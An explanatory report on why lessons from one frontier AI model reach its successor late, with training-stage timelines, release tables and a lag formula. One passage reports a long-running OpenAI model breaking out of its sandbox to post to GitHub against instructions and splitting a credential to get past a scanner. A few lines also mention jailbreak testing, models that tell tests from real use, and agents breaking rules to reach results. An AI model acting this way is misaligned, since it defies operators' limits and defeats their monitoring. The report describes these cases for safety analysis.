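# How overlapping training runs delay the lessons of one frontier AI model reaching the next

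## How frontier models are trained and released

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer builds one in stages over many months, then releases it to the public, and starts work on its successor before that release. By the time users discover a model's problems, the developer has often made many of the decisions about the next one, so some of those discoveries come too late to change it. How many come too late depends on which decisions are still open at each stage.

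In this report, N is a released model and N+1 is the same developer's next release. Each release counts as one generation, even if two releases share the same first stage of training.

### From plan to public release

Before any large run begins, developers collect training data, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They also settle design questions on models small enough to train cheaply. The makers of Olmo 3, a family of language models with unusually full public documentation, built a collection of benchmarks for this purpose (*Olmo 3*, 2025). At this stage developers can still change everything, from the size of the network to the text it will learn from. But they have little evidence to guide them, because the model does not exist yet and they can only test smaller substitutes.

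Planning produces a training recipe, which consists of the data, task environments, graders, code and settings that the developer will use. A task environment is a practice setting, such as a code repository with a bug in it, and a grader is the program, model or person that scores the result. Developers reuse recipes for later models. When OpenAI released two cheaper relatives of its flagship GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it had trained them with similar methods. Developers also reuse safeguards. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for the two models before it.

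Pretraining is the first stage of training and usually the longest. The network learns to predict a very large body of text and other data by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, in response to its errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, from which a developer can make several released models. A base model mostly just continues whatever text it receives. During pretraining, the developer has logs showing how fast the prediction error is falling and benchmark scores from saved intermediate copies of the model, but these indicate little about how the finished assistant will treat a user.

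Once the main training run is under way, the design of the network is fixed, and so is the influence of the text it has already trained on. To remove the effect of a bad batch of documents, engineers would have to return to a copy of the model saved before the batch went in and repeat the run from there. The freeze point of a stage is the moment after which the developer can't change that stage without restarting or partly redoing it. Different parts of one model freeze at different times. The Olmo 3 team pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (fragments of text), then trained on 100 billion more in a step called midtraining, and on another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model could handle. Those last two steps make up a few per cent of the total, and a team could in principle keep revising the data for them long after the main run had begun.

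All later training is called post-training. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns from chosen examples of good answers. The base model is fixed by this point, but a team can still rewrite the examples and run this step again far more cheaply than it could repeat pretraining. Fine-tuning produces the first version that behaves like an assistant, so testers can ask it questions and read the replies. Preparing the training data can still be a large job. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an audit of Olmo 3's environmental impact, reports that generating synthetic data for post-training took about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer.

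The model then undergoes reinforcement learning (RL). It attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards outputs that score highly. Scores on some tasks reflect human preferences, while in mathematics and coding a program can often check the answer. Developers can change tasks and graders during a run, but habits the model learned from a faulty grader stay in the weights until further training removes them or the team returns to an earlier copy of the model.

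RL also yields far richer evidence than pretraining, because the model is now acting, often with software tools, and usually writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. In August 2026 OpenAI described monitoring both the actions and the chain of thought during RL, aiming to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects something concerning. Developers can therefore discover some of a model's failures months before any customer uses the model.

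One base model can go through post-training more than once. Olmo 3's instruction-following and reasoning models, for example, share a base that includes a first round of fine-tuning, and each then gets its own further training. Releases built on the same base share any fault in it until post-training corrects or hides it.

Developers begin evaluating a model during post-training, when they alternate between training and testing, and they run a fuller set of tests before release. They publish a system card with the model, which describes its testing and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attempts to talk the model out of its refusals ("jailbreaks"), malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, invented facts and deception in coding work. It also includes examinations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

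Some corrections still take little work at this late point. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted what those two models refuse after it saw their resistance to jailbreaks weaken. A developer can also decline to release a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But fixing a fault that requires different pretraining data would mean repeating months of work.

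Employees usually work with a model before the public does, and they report failures that the tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two such failures in a model built to work unattended for long periods. The model was told to post results only to Slack, an office messaging service, but the rules of the benchmark it was working on asked for a submission to GitHub, a public site for code. It followed the benchmark's rules, spending an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed software environment meant to block such access, and then posting its results to GitHub. On another task it split a login credential into two fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It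 could apply these fixes to the same model that had failed because it still controlled who could use it.

Public release also tends to happen in steps. GPT-6 Astra went first to selected organisations, and paying customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). After release, the evidence includes more user complaints, records of misuse and findings from outside researchers than any internal team could produce. The developer can go on fine-tuning the model, but a deployment patch is quicker. This is a repair outside the weights, such as a filter, a rollback to an earlier version, or a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. A patch can protect the users of model N while leaving the fault in its weights and, if the fault came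 from the recipe, in the recipe too.

In practice, these stages often overlap, as Bengio and colleagues note. They also note that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that development, testing and operation are harder to separate for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps with little supervision. It also says that tests before deployment are by themselves a poor guide to how such agents will behave in use.

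### Two models at once

Take an invented developer that releases model N at the start of April and model N+1 at the start of October.

| Month | Model N | Model N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Supervised fine-tuning | Planning and small-scale tests |
| February | Reinforcement learning | Planning and small-scale tests |
| March | Evaluation and internal use | Pretraining starts |
| April | Public release | Pretraining |
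| May | Users report a fault | Pretraining |
| June | Engineers trace the cause | Pretraining ends |
| July | A tested fix exists | Supervised fine-tuning |
| August | Public use | Reinforcement learning |
| September | Public use | Evaluation and internal use |
| October | Public use | Public release |

When the pretraining of N+1 starts in March, the developer has not yet released model N. The first complaints about N arrive in May, and the fix is ready in July. If the fix consists of better fine-tuning examples or a corrected grader, N+1 can still use it, because its post-training is only beginning. If the fix requires different pretraining data, it comes four months after the run started, and the developer must either redo work or leave the repair to the release after N+1. Had a monitor flagged the same fault in early February, during N's reinforcement learning, and had the engineers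 worked fast, even a change to the pretraining data might have been ready in time.

Real schedules are mostly secret, but OpenAI has confirmed the overlap. Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications, told reporters at the launch of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, "We work on multiple iterations of models at a time" (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025). She also said the company had been building GPT-5.2 "for many months", and Fortune (2025) noted that its predecessor, GPT-5.1, had come out less than a month before. So OpenAI did most of the work on GPT-5.2 before the public had used GPT-5.1. In a later case, OpenAI paused large RL runs for future versions of Astra while it tightened security, then restarted a large run on 28 August 2026, six days before the first Astra was released.

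### Why developers overlap the work

Chips cost money even when idle. If 100,000 chips sat unused for 30 days, the developer would lose 72 million chip-hours, worth $144 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can use the chips between training runs to serve customers or run smaller experiments. But there is little spare capacity, and safety measures use the same chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the controls OpenAI announced in August 2026 add an average of 20 per cent to the computing load of some parts of training.

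The division of labour also encourages training runs to overlap. Pretraining needs huge amounts of computing power and data, while post-training needs a lot of human work, and different teams tend to handle them. Once the pretraining team hands over the base model for N, it has little left to do on N, so the obvious next step is to start N+1.

Competition can also affect release dates. In late 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red" and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. The encyclopaedia article *GPT 5.2* cites press reports that this brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward from late December to 11 December. Simo said the code red had helped but did not explain the timing. On either account, competition moved the launch by a few weeks at most. To respond quickly to a rival, a developer needs a model that is already well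 under way, as GPT-5.2 was.

According to the same article, two successors to GPT-5.2 came out within three months. GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026, as Mint's *GPT-5.5 launched* reported. OpenAI's index of releases lists five more launches of general models between July and October, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November alongside a cheaper version.

| OpenAI release | Date | Days since the previous row |
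|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October 2026 | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 22 |

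The average gap between launches is 38 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Says New Model Adept At Making AI Better* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joked at the GPT-5.5 briefing that people would probably find it hard to tell one release from another. Several of the launches are cheaper or specialised versions, and the gaps between the main models are longer, from 49 to 84 days. Whole version numbers are much further apart, with just over a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

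The choice of count matters because a three-month repair spans two or three releases at the 38-day pace, but only a quarter of the interval between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Outsiders usually cannot tell which releases share a base model, because developers publish little about how they build their most advanced systems.

### Iterative deployment

Developers also defend frequent release on safety grounds. Under a policy called iterative deployment, they release successive models and use what they learn from each to make the next one safer. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's explanation of why it adopted the policy. OpenAI used to expect human-level AI to arrive in one sudden leap. It thought it could only practise for that moment, so it withheld an early model, GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, OpenAI argues, the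 way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system", and gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

In July 2026, after the trouble with its long-running model, OpenAI again argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer has to combine tests with close monitoring and keep the ability to pause or roll back. The episode is good evidence for that claim about tests, but weaker evidence that lessons pass from one model to the next, since OpenAI repaired the same model during limited internal use. A lesson from the public release of N helps N+1 only if it arrives before N+1 has finished the stage where the lesson would apply.

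## The argument that fixes arrive a generation late

From here it is a short step to the claim that repairs always arrive at least one model late, so every release goes out with faults that its maker could have avoided with a little more time. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. The important failures of N show only late in its testing, or once people are using it.
2. Engineers then need time to find the cause and to produce a fix that they have tested.
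3. By the time they have the fix, N+1 has passed the freeze point of the training stage that needs it.
4. The developer can't cheaply redo that stage.
5. So the developer trains N+1 without the lesson of N.

This wording is a reconstruction. Parts of the argument appear in several places, in both engineering and AI, usually to support some other point.

### Where the argument comes from

Makers of physical products have long known this problem. Fred Schenkelberg writes on the engineering site Accendo Reliability that when a product fails in customers' hands, its designers are already busy with the next one. The fullest data come from Dogan's (2009) doctoral thesis about a large motor vehicle manufacturer, *Carryover Parts and New Product Reliability*, which tested the common belief that parts reused from an older model are dependable because customers have already used them. The case for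 iterative deployment rests on a similar idea.

The belief was wrong at this company. Across 125 new products, reused parts accounted for 43 per cent of failures and 47 per cent of warranty costs. To find out why, Dogan compared the dates of 2,024 problems with the time between one generation of a product and the next. Engineers solved the median problem when 91 per cent of that time had passed. Of the problems they solved, they solved 59 per cent after the "design freeze", the company's target date for ending changes to the next product.

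Most of the delay came before anyone could start work. On average, the third report of a failure came about two years after the first defective machine was built, and engineers then took nine months to solve the problem. Responsibility was also unclear. Managers in charge of customers' problems and managers of the new-product teams each described the carried-over problems as ones the other group had not fixed. Dogan's interviews suggest that the company barely noticed the issue in earlier years, when generations were further apart and engineers had more time.

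In AI, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on the transition to AI systems generally smarter than humans, makes an early related argument. It defends gradual release as "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", but also says that developers may at some point need an independent review before they start to train future systems. One reason to review that early is that many important choices have already been made by the time a model is released.

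*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* comes closest to this argument. It is an online proposal for a regulator that would cap the size of training runs and raise the cap in steps. Nobody could train a model of size N+1 until researchers had studied models of size N and built tests from what they found. One advantage the proposal lists is that people would have time to learn the lessons of each generation and use them in the next training runs. However, N refers to model sizes across the whole industry, not to one company's releases. The proposal also doesn't specify how long each step should last, which depends on how late the lessons now arrive.

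People who build products on AI models make a looser version of the complaint. The April 2026 tianpan.co blog post *Why Your AI Model Is Always 6 Months Behind* says that by the time a team hears of a user's bad experience, the team's model is six months out of date. The figure is a round number, not a measurement of the lag at a frontier developer.

### What would refute each step

The claim that important failures show late would be wrong if most serious faults in developers' records appeared early, say in the first weeks of N's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's model for long unattended work is evidence for the claim. According to OpenAI, earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while this one often kept looking for a way round it. Engineers who knew only the earlier models had no example of this behaviour to build a test from, and they discovered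 it when staff started using the new model.

Developers could look for problems sooner, however. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training instead of just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, warned that a clever enough misaligned model, meaning one with aims that its developers did not intend, "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". This also counts against the idea that the evidence comes late, because harm during training would give the developer evidence at that stage, provided that somebody is watching for it.

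It might even be possible to predict a failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper on using AI to post-train other AI models, suggests training a forecaster on past generations to predict what else might go wrong with a new model, given its training setup, its capabilities and the failures of its earlier relatives. With a good forecaster, engineers could start on a repair before N had failed. This is only a suggestion for future research, and the paper makes it because some failures have no benchmark. They are either new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Early discovery is therefore most likely for faults that people already know how to look for.

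Hardly anyone would deny that repairs take some time, so a critic of the premise would have to show that developers usually have a tested fix within days, or before release. AI has some advantages over vehicles, because a chatbot doesn't have to be physically shipped, every copy has the same fault, and users can complain on the first day. Even for physical goods, the wait can be much shorter than Dogan found. *Field Reliability Prediction in Consumer Electronics Using Warranty Data* shows that about three months of warranty records can be enough to estimate how a product's failures will develop, as long as the records reach the quality department.

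But a fault that is reported quickly can still take a long time to fix. Engineers have to work out whether it came from the pretraining text, the fine-tuning examples, a grader or something else, and then check that their fix works without breaking anything. Rare faults are slow at both stages, because engineers need many trials to tell whether each attempted fix has worked.

A developer could show whether N+1 has passed the relevant freeze point by publishing, for each serious fault, the date it had a fix and the date it closed the stage of N+1 that needed the fix. OpenAI has confirmed that it overlaps its models, but that confirmation doesn't show which stages of the next one were still open.

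A result in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) hints that developers can still change post-training late in a model's development. The paper measured how often models declined to continue a misaligned course of action after seeing a record in which they had apparently begun it. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined about 91 per cent of the time and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 76 per cent. The paper says this is probably because Haiku had more recent safety training. Haiku came out only 16 days after Sonnet, according to release dates listed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. If this explanation is right, an improvement that missed Sonnet reached Haiku about two weeks later. Anthropic had probably begun the improvement before Sonnet's release, because 16 days is very little time to learn from the public's use of a model. The difference in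 size, or other differences between the models, might also explain the gap.

The claim that a stage is too expensive to redo would be wrong if developers regularly redid it. Under Anthropic's plan, called the Bumpers approach, the company would keep monitoring a model after starting to roll it out, and would return to an earlier step if it saw substantial warning signs of misalignment. Anthropic hypothesizes that a fairly small number of rounds would produce a model with no remaining warning signs, but says it isn't certain. Because this is a plan, it is weaker evidence against the claim than a record of runs that a company had actually repeated.

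How much a developer will spend to fix a fault also depends on how serious the fault is. A developer that would never repeat pretraining to remove an irritating turn of phrase might do so to remove a tendency to sabotage users' work.

Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by looking for N's faults in N+1. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios and measured how often each broke a rule in pursuit of a result. The rate of violations fell in five families and rose in four. So a newer model isn't reliably safer, but this result has several possible explanations. The developer may have introduced a new fault while training the successor in families where the rate rose, and the improvement in the others may have come from work that began before the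 older model's release. To demonstrate a lag, researchers would have to follow one fault through several releases and find it still present in N+1, then gone from the first model trained with the fix.

### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of the argument is that every important fix misses N+1. OpenAI's long-running model is a counterexample, since N itself received the repair. A defender could reply that the argument concerns only faults that public use reveals, but would then have to show that those are the important ones and that none of them can be fixed quickly. The strong claim was false even at Dogan's vehicle maker, where engineers solved two in five problems before the freeze.

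The weak version of the argument is that some kinds of fix come too late for model N+1. This is close to certain for faults that only different pretraining data would cure, whenever the pretraining of N+1 starts before N is released. The weak version is easy to accept because it leaves open how many serious faults are of that kind.

The dispute about iterative deployment depends on whether the most dangerous faults are mostly ones whose fixes arrive late. Even if every fix for tone and formatting came three models late, the safety case for learning from release would hardly weaken. It would weaken a great deal if the fix for models that deceive their operators came late, even if every other fix arrived on time.

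Slow repairs are easy to confuse with the lag caused by overlapping training runs. If engineers need two years to understand a fault and the developer takes one year to build a model, the next model will lack the fix even if the developer never works on two models at once. Ending the overlap would do little in this case, and better research methods would help more.

The other worry is that there may be no lesson, or nobody able to apply it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* imagines a person who obtains a useful design from a future language model without thinking to ask whether others could turn it into a bomb. The design spreads, and eventually people discover that they can. Testing had not revealed the danger, so no fix was being prepared for the next model. A first failure could also be so destructive that a developer gets no chance to build a corrected successor. OpenAI had this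 in mind when it wrote of minimising "one shot to get it right" situations. A developer could face either problem even if it left a year between models, and might avoid both despite a long lag.

### Calculating the lag

The lag depends on three lengths of time. The simple model below is this report's own, with all times given in months from the release of N.

- The repair time, D, runs from the release of N until a tested fix exists. It is negative if the fix exists before the release.
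- The lead time, L, runs from the freeze point of the stage that needs the fix to the release of the model in training.
- The release interval, R, is the time between one release and the next.

The generation lag, j, is the number of releases from N to the first one trained with the fix. If j is 1, N's immediate successor has the fix.

The developer releases N+1 at month R, N+2 at month 2R, and in general N+j at month jR. The relevant stage of N+j freezes L months earlier, at jR − L. A fix that exists from month D can enter that stage only if D is no later than the freeze:

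D ≤ jR − L

Rearranged, this becomes j ≥ (D + L)/R. The lag is the smallest whole number that satisfies it:

j = ⌈(D + L)/R⌉

The brackets mean "round up". N+1 has the fix only if D + L ≤ R, that is, if the repair time and the lead time together fit between two releases. If D is negative enough that D + L ≤ 0, the fix was ready by N's own freeze point, and N can include it.

The formula also distinguishes delays caused by overlap from delays caused by slow repair. When L is greater than R, the relevant stage of N+1 freezes before N is released, so no fix for a fault discovered after that release can reach N+1, however quickly the engineers work. When L is smaller than R, they have R − L months to find and repair the fault, so success depends on their speed.

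For the hypothetical developer in the previous section, R is 6, D is 3, and L is 7 for a pretraining fix. The lag is (3 + 7)/6, or about 1.7, which rounds up to 2.

If the same developer releases a model every four months, D is still 3. The lead time is 7 months for a change to the pretraining data and 1 month for a change to reinforcement learning.

| Model | Month of release | Pretraining freezes at month | RL freezes at month |
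|---|---|---|---|
| N+1 | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| N+2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| N+3 | 12 | 5 | 11 |

A pretraining fix that is ready in month 3 comes too late for N+1 and N+2, so N+3 is the first model to have it. The formula gives the same result, since 10/4 is 2.5, which rounds up to j = 3. An RL fix reaches N+1 because 4/4 is exactly 1, but a few more days of testing would push it back to N+2. The lag is therefore one release or three, depending on which stage needs the change, even with the same fault-finding and the same engineers.

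Suppose next that the developer trains twice as fast, halving both R and L, while its engineers still need three months for a repair. The pretraining fix now has a lag of 6.5/2, or 3.25, which rounds up to 4. The RL fix has a lag of 3.5/2, or 1.75, which rounds up to 2. Each fix arrives one generation later than before because only training became faster. If the engineers also halve their repair time, to a month and a half, the lags return to 3 and 1. Dividing all three durations by the same number doesn't change j, which depends only on their ratios.

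Dogan found the same pattern in a far more detailed simulation of the vehicle maker. As the time between generations shrank from 100 months to 25, a larger share of defects came from reused parts, because engineers had less time to learn of a problem and fix it.

AI developers have shortened their intervals too. By Epoch AI's dates, Anthropic released seven Opus models from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, an average of 71 days apart. The first three gaps averaged 86 days and the last three 56. Dogan's simulation assumed 50 months between generations, in line with the records of the company Dogan studied, and the average problem took about 33 months to be discovered and resolved, or two-thirds of the gap. At a 71-day pace, Anthropic would have to discover and repair a fault in 47 days to keep the same proportion.

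It is uncertain whether fixes can keep up with releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in explaining why the company revised its safety rules, notes that more frequent releases require evaluations that can scale. Automated tests and AI researchers may well speed up the repair of familiar faults, but it is harder to see how they would make rare faults appear sooner.

### Releases, months and capability

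A lag counted in releases can grow even when the fix arrives sooner. When the invented developer trained twice as fast, its pretraining fix went from three releases late to four, but the delay fell from twelve months (three releases at four-month intervals) to eight (four at two-month intervals). Measured in months, the lag is jR, which always falls between D + L and D + L + R. Releasing more often can shorten a finished fix's wait for the next model, but it can't bring the total lag below D + L.

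A third measure, the capability gained during the lag, may matter more for safety than either of the others. If models improve quickly, a fault that did little harm in N could do much more in a stronger successor. The gain is jR multiplied by the rate at which models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, provides an estimate of that rate. On data from 1 September 2026, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The earlier trend, for models without extended reasoning, was 6 points a year.

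| Case | R | L | D | Lag in releases | Lag in months | Index points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining fix | 4 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| RL fix | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Pretraining fix, faster training | 2 | 3.5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9.3 |
| RL fix, faster training | 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Pretraining fix, faster training and repair | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| RL fix, faster training and repair | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.3 |

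In the top row, the first repaired model would be 14 points stronger than N, slightly more than the gap between GPT-5, at 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5, at 162.5 the following June. The strongest model still carrying the fault would be N+2, which comes out after eight months with a gain of about 9 points. In the second row, no successor carries the fault because N+1 already has the fix.

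These gains all assume that progress continues at 14 points a year even when releases come twice as often. If faster training also doubled the rate of progress, the pretraining fix in the third row would come after a gain of nearly 19 points instead of 9. The speed-up would then have increased the lag in capability as well as in releases, even though it shortened the wait in months.

Recent history gives some support to the steadier assumption. The Opus line gained about 17 points a year over its three longer gaps between releases and about 14 over its three shorter ones. These estimates are rough, because a single model's score is often uncertain by two or three points either way, but they show no sign of faster progress when releases were more frequent. Anthropic seems to have released a similar amount of improvement in smaller steps.

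The number of releases before a fix arrives is a poor measure of delay if a developer releases small improvements often enough. Brockman of OpenAI once pointed out that a company could release successive saved copies from a single training run, so the public would get a steady series of slightly better models instead of rare large upgrades. With weekly releases, the RL fix in the example would come 18 releases late, but only about four months after N.

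### Where the model is too simple

The gaps between releases in the Opus line ranged from 42 to 111 days, so a fix that just misses one release may wait anywhere from six weeks to almost four months for the next. Anyone with a developer's actual calendar could look for the first model whose relevant stage froze after the fix was ready, instead of using the average.

The calculation also assumes that every release goes through every stage afresh, but releases that share a base model share its pretraining. If one base supports three releases, a change to the pretraining data has to wait for the next base. For a pretraining fix, R should therefore be the time between new base models, and the result then has to be converted back into releases. Outsiders seldom know which models share a base, so they can calculate the lag of a post-training fix more confidently than that of a pretraining fix.

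A freeze point is rarely a single date. A fix that arrives partway through a run may still get into N+1 in a weakened form, but the formula counts it as either a complete success or a complete miss.

The model also covers only one fault and one fix. In practice engineers have a queue of problems, and time spent on one lengthens D for the others. A fix for N may not work on N+1, which can differ in size, data and abilities. A fix may also remove only the behaviour that testers observed and leave the cause in place, so that the fault seems to be gone but is just harder to find. The people who have the fix also need to pass it to the people training the next model. At Dogan's vehicle maker, each group regarded the carried-over problems as the other's job, which caused a delay that a formula based on training schedules would not include.

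## How the length of a training run affects the lag

When a fix needs different pretraining data, the training run takes up much of the lead time, so longer runs tend to lengthen the lag. Shorter runs should reduce it, but the run is only part of the wait between choosing the data and releasing the model, and developers that train faster usually release faster too.

### How long runs take

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the time spent training frontier language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate covers 38 models, each among the five largest by training compute when it came out. Epoch AI found slower growth, about 1.2-fold a year, for notable AI models of all kinds since 2010.

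The individual runs behind these trends look less steady. Epoch's list includes six language models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps researchers usually count to measure how much computing goes into a model.

| Model | Developer | Published | Operations (×10²⁵) | Training time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 | 100 |
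| Mistral Large | Mistral AI | February 2024 | 1.1 | 104 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | NVIDIA | June 2024 | 1.8 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 | 89 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 35 | 90 |

Training Grok 3 took about 17 times as much computing as GPT-4 but five fewer days, so xAI must have used more or faster chips. Before GPT-4, developers had been lengthening their runs, from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 64 for Google's PaLM in 2022. Since GPT-4, the largest runs seem to have settled at about three months, though that is based on only six models. Some smaller models took longer. LG's EXAONE 4.0 took 133 days in 2025, and Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 180, the most for any language model on the list.

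EXAONE 4.0 is also the most recent entry, from July 2025. The list has no Claude model and no OpenAI model after GPT-4, so anyone who applies the lag formula to OpenAI or Anthropic today has to guess this part of the lead time.

### The longest worthwhile run

There is an economic reason to expect training runs to stop getting longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer with a fixed budget that wants to do as much computing as possible in a run that must finish by a deadline. Buying chips early gives the developer more time to train, but waiting lets it buy better chips for the same money.

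Let g be the yearly rate at which chips improve, so that the computing power a dollar buys at time S is H₀e^(gS). A run from S until the deadline then yields, for each dollar:

F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

To find the best starting time, differentiate with respect to S and set the result to zero:

H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

The part outside the brackets is never zero, so g(T − S) must equal 1, and the best length for the run is:

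T − S = 1/g

Their estimate for hardware was g = 0.281, which makes the best length for a training run about 3.55 years. At that rate, chips improve by 2.3 per cent in a month. With ten years left before the deadline, waiting a month uses only 0.8 per cent of the remaining time, so the developer should wait. With one year left, it uses more than 8 per cent, so the developer should already have started. The gain and the loss are equal when about three and a half years remain.

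Progress in training methods shortens the best length further, because a developer largely commits to its methods when the run begins. Sevilla and colleagues used an older estimate that algorithms had become 44 times more efficient in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. Adding the hardware rate gives 0.822, which reduces the best length to 1.22 years. Epoch AI later repeated the calculation with faster progress, a factor of 3 a year for algorithms and 1.35 for hardware. The corresponding rates of 1.10 and 0.30 add up to 1.40, so the longest worthwhile run is about 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The trend in run lengths would reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

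Growing budgets are another reason to wait before starting a run, and including them lowers the 2022 estimate of the best length to 6.5 months. This assumes that a developer can't add chips once the run has started. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer spends new money on new chips during the run, which raises the best length to 10.2 months.

A developer loses little by stopping well short of the limit. According to the formula, a run half as long as the best one yields 82 per cent as much computing per dollar, after allowing for better methods. If the best length is 8.6 months, a three-month run yields about two-thirds of the maximum. A company worried about its rivals could easily accept that loss to release sooner or keep its plans flexible.

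The theory does not describe developers' actual choices well. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme for Harvard students, compared it with data on 95 runs. On average, developers used chips about two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the computing they got for their money. Longer runs did not use worse chips, as would be expected if developers were trading run length against chip quality. New chips arrive only every year or two, so waiting a few months often gains nothing, and a company can keep using its chips after the run ends. Researchers connected with the open-source group EleutherAI also said they found hardware progress too hard to predict to plan around.

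The critics were more than 95 per cent confident that the theory describes past decisions wrongly, but they found most of its limits plausible. The longest run in their data lasted six months, which exceeded only the tightest limit they tested, 5.4 months. They suggested a rough ceiling of about six months until 2030, so the 8.6-month figure is more useful as an upper bound than as a forecast. If run lengths had followed the 1.4-times trend, a frontier run in late 2026 would take about seven months, and no developer has disclosed one that long.

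The longest worthwhile training run would be shorter if training methods improved faster. It would be 4.6 months if algorithms improved tenfold a year instead of threefold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports a warning from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that research done by AI could bring a surge of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

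Safety fixes belong in the same calculation, although nobody in this debate includes them. Like other improvements, a fix to the pretraining data is available to a developer only if it starts the run later. If the developer valued a year's worth of such fixes as highly as a 50 per cent gain in efficiency, g would rise by 0.41 and the best length would fall from 8.6 months to 6.7. A developer that cared only about capability would therefore choose runs that are too long for safety.

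### Planning before the run and work after it

The developer also spends time preparing for the run. It can change its data until training begins, but a late change may force it to repeat its small-scale tests, so in practice it settles its plans some weeks earlier. The ideas behind those plans can be much older. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*, Brockman described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. If so, the work began more than a year before the public could use GPT-5.

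Long preparation can also help with safety. OpenAI attributed the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra to several long-running projects, including changes to pretraining. A team that studies a type of failure for years doesn't have to wait for users of model N to report it, and may have a fix before N comes out.

There is little evidence about how long post-training, testing and release take at OpenAI, and it is all second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relays a report about a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud. He expected to have a "very strong model" in "a few weeks". Miraflow, a software vendor, identifies Spud as GPT-5.5. Altman's forecast didn't include a release date, but he evidently thought most of the remaining work would take weeks.

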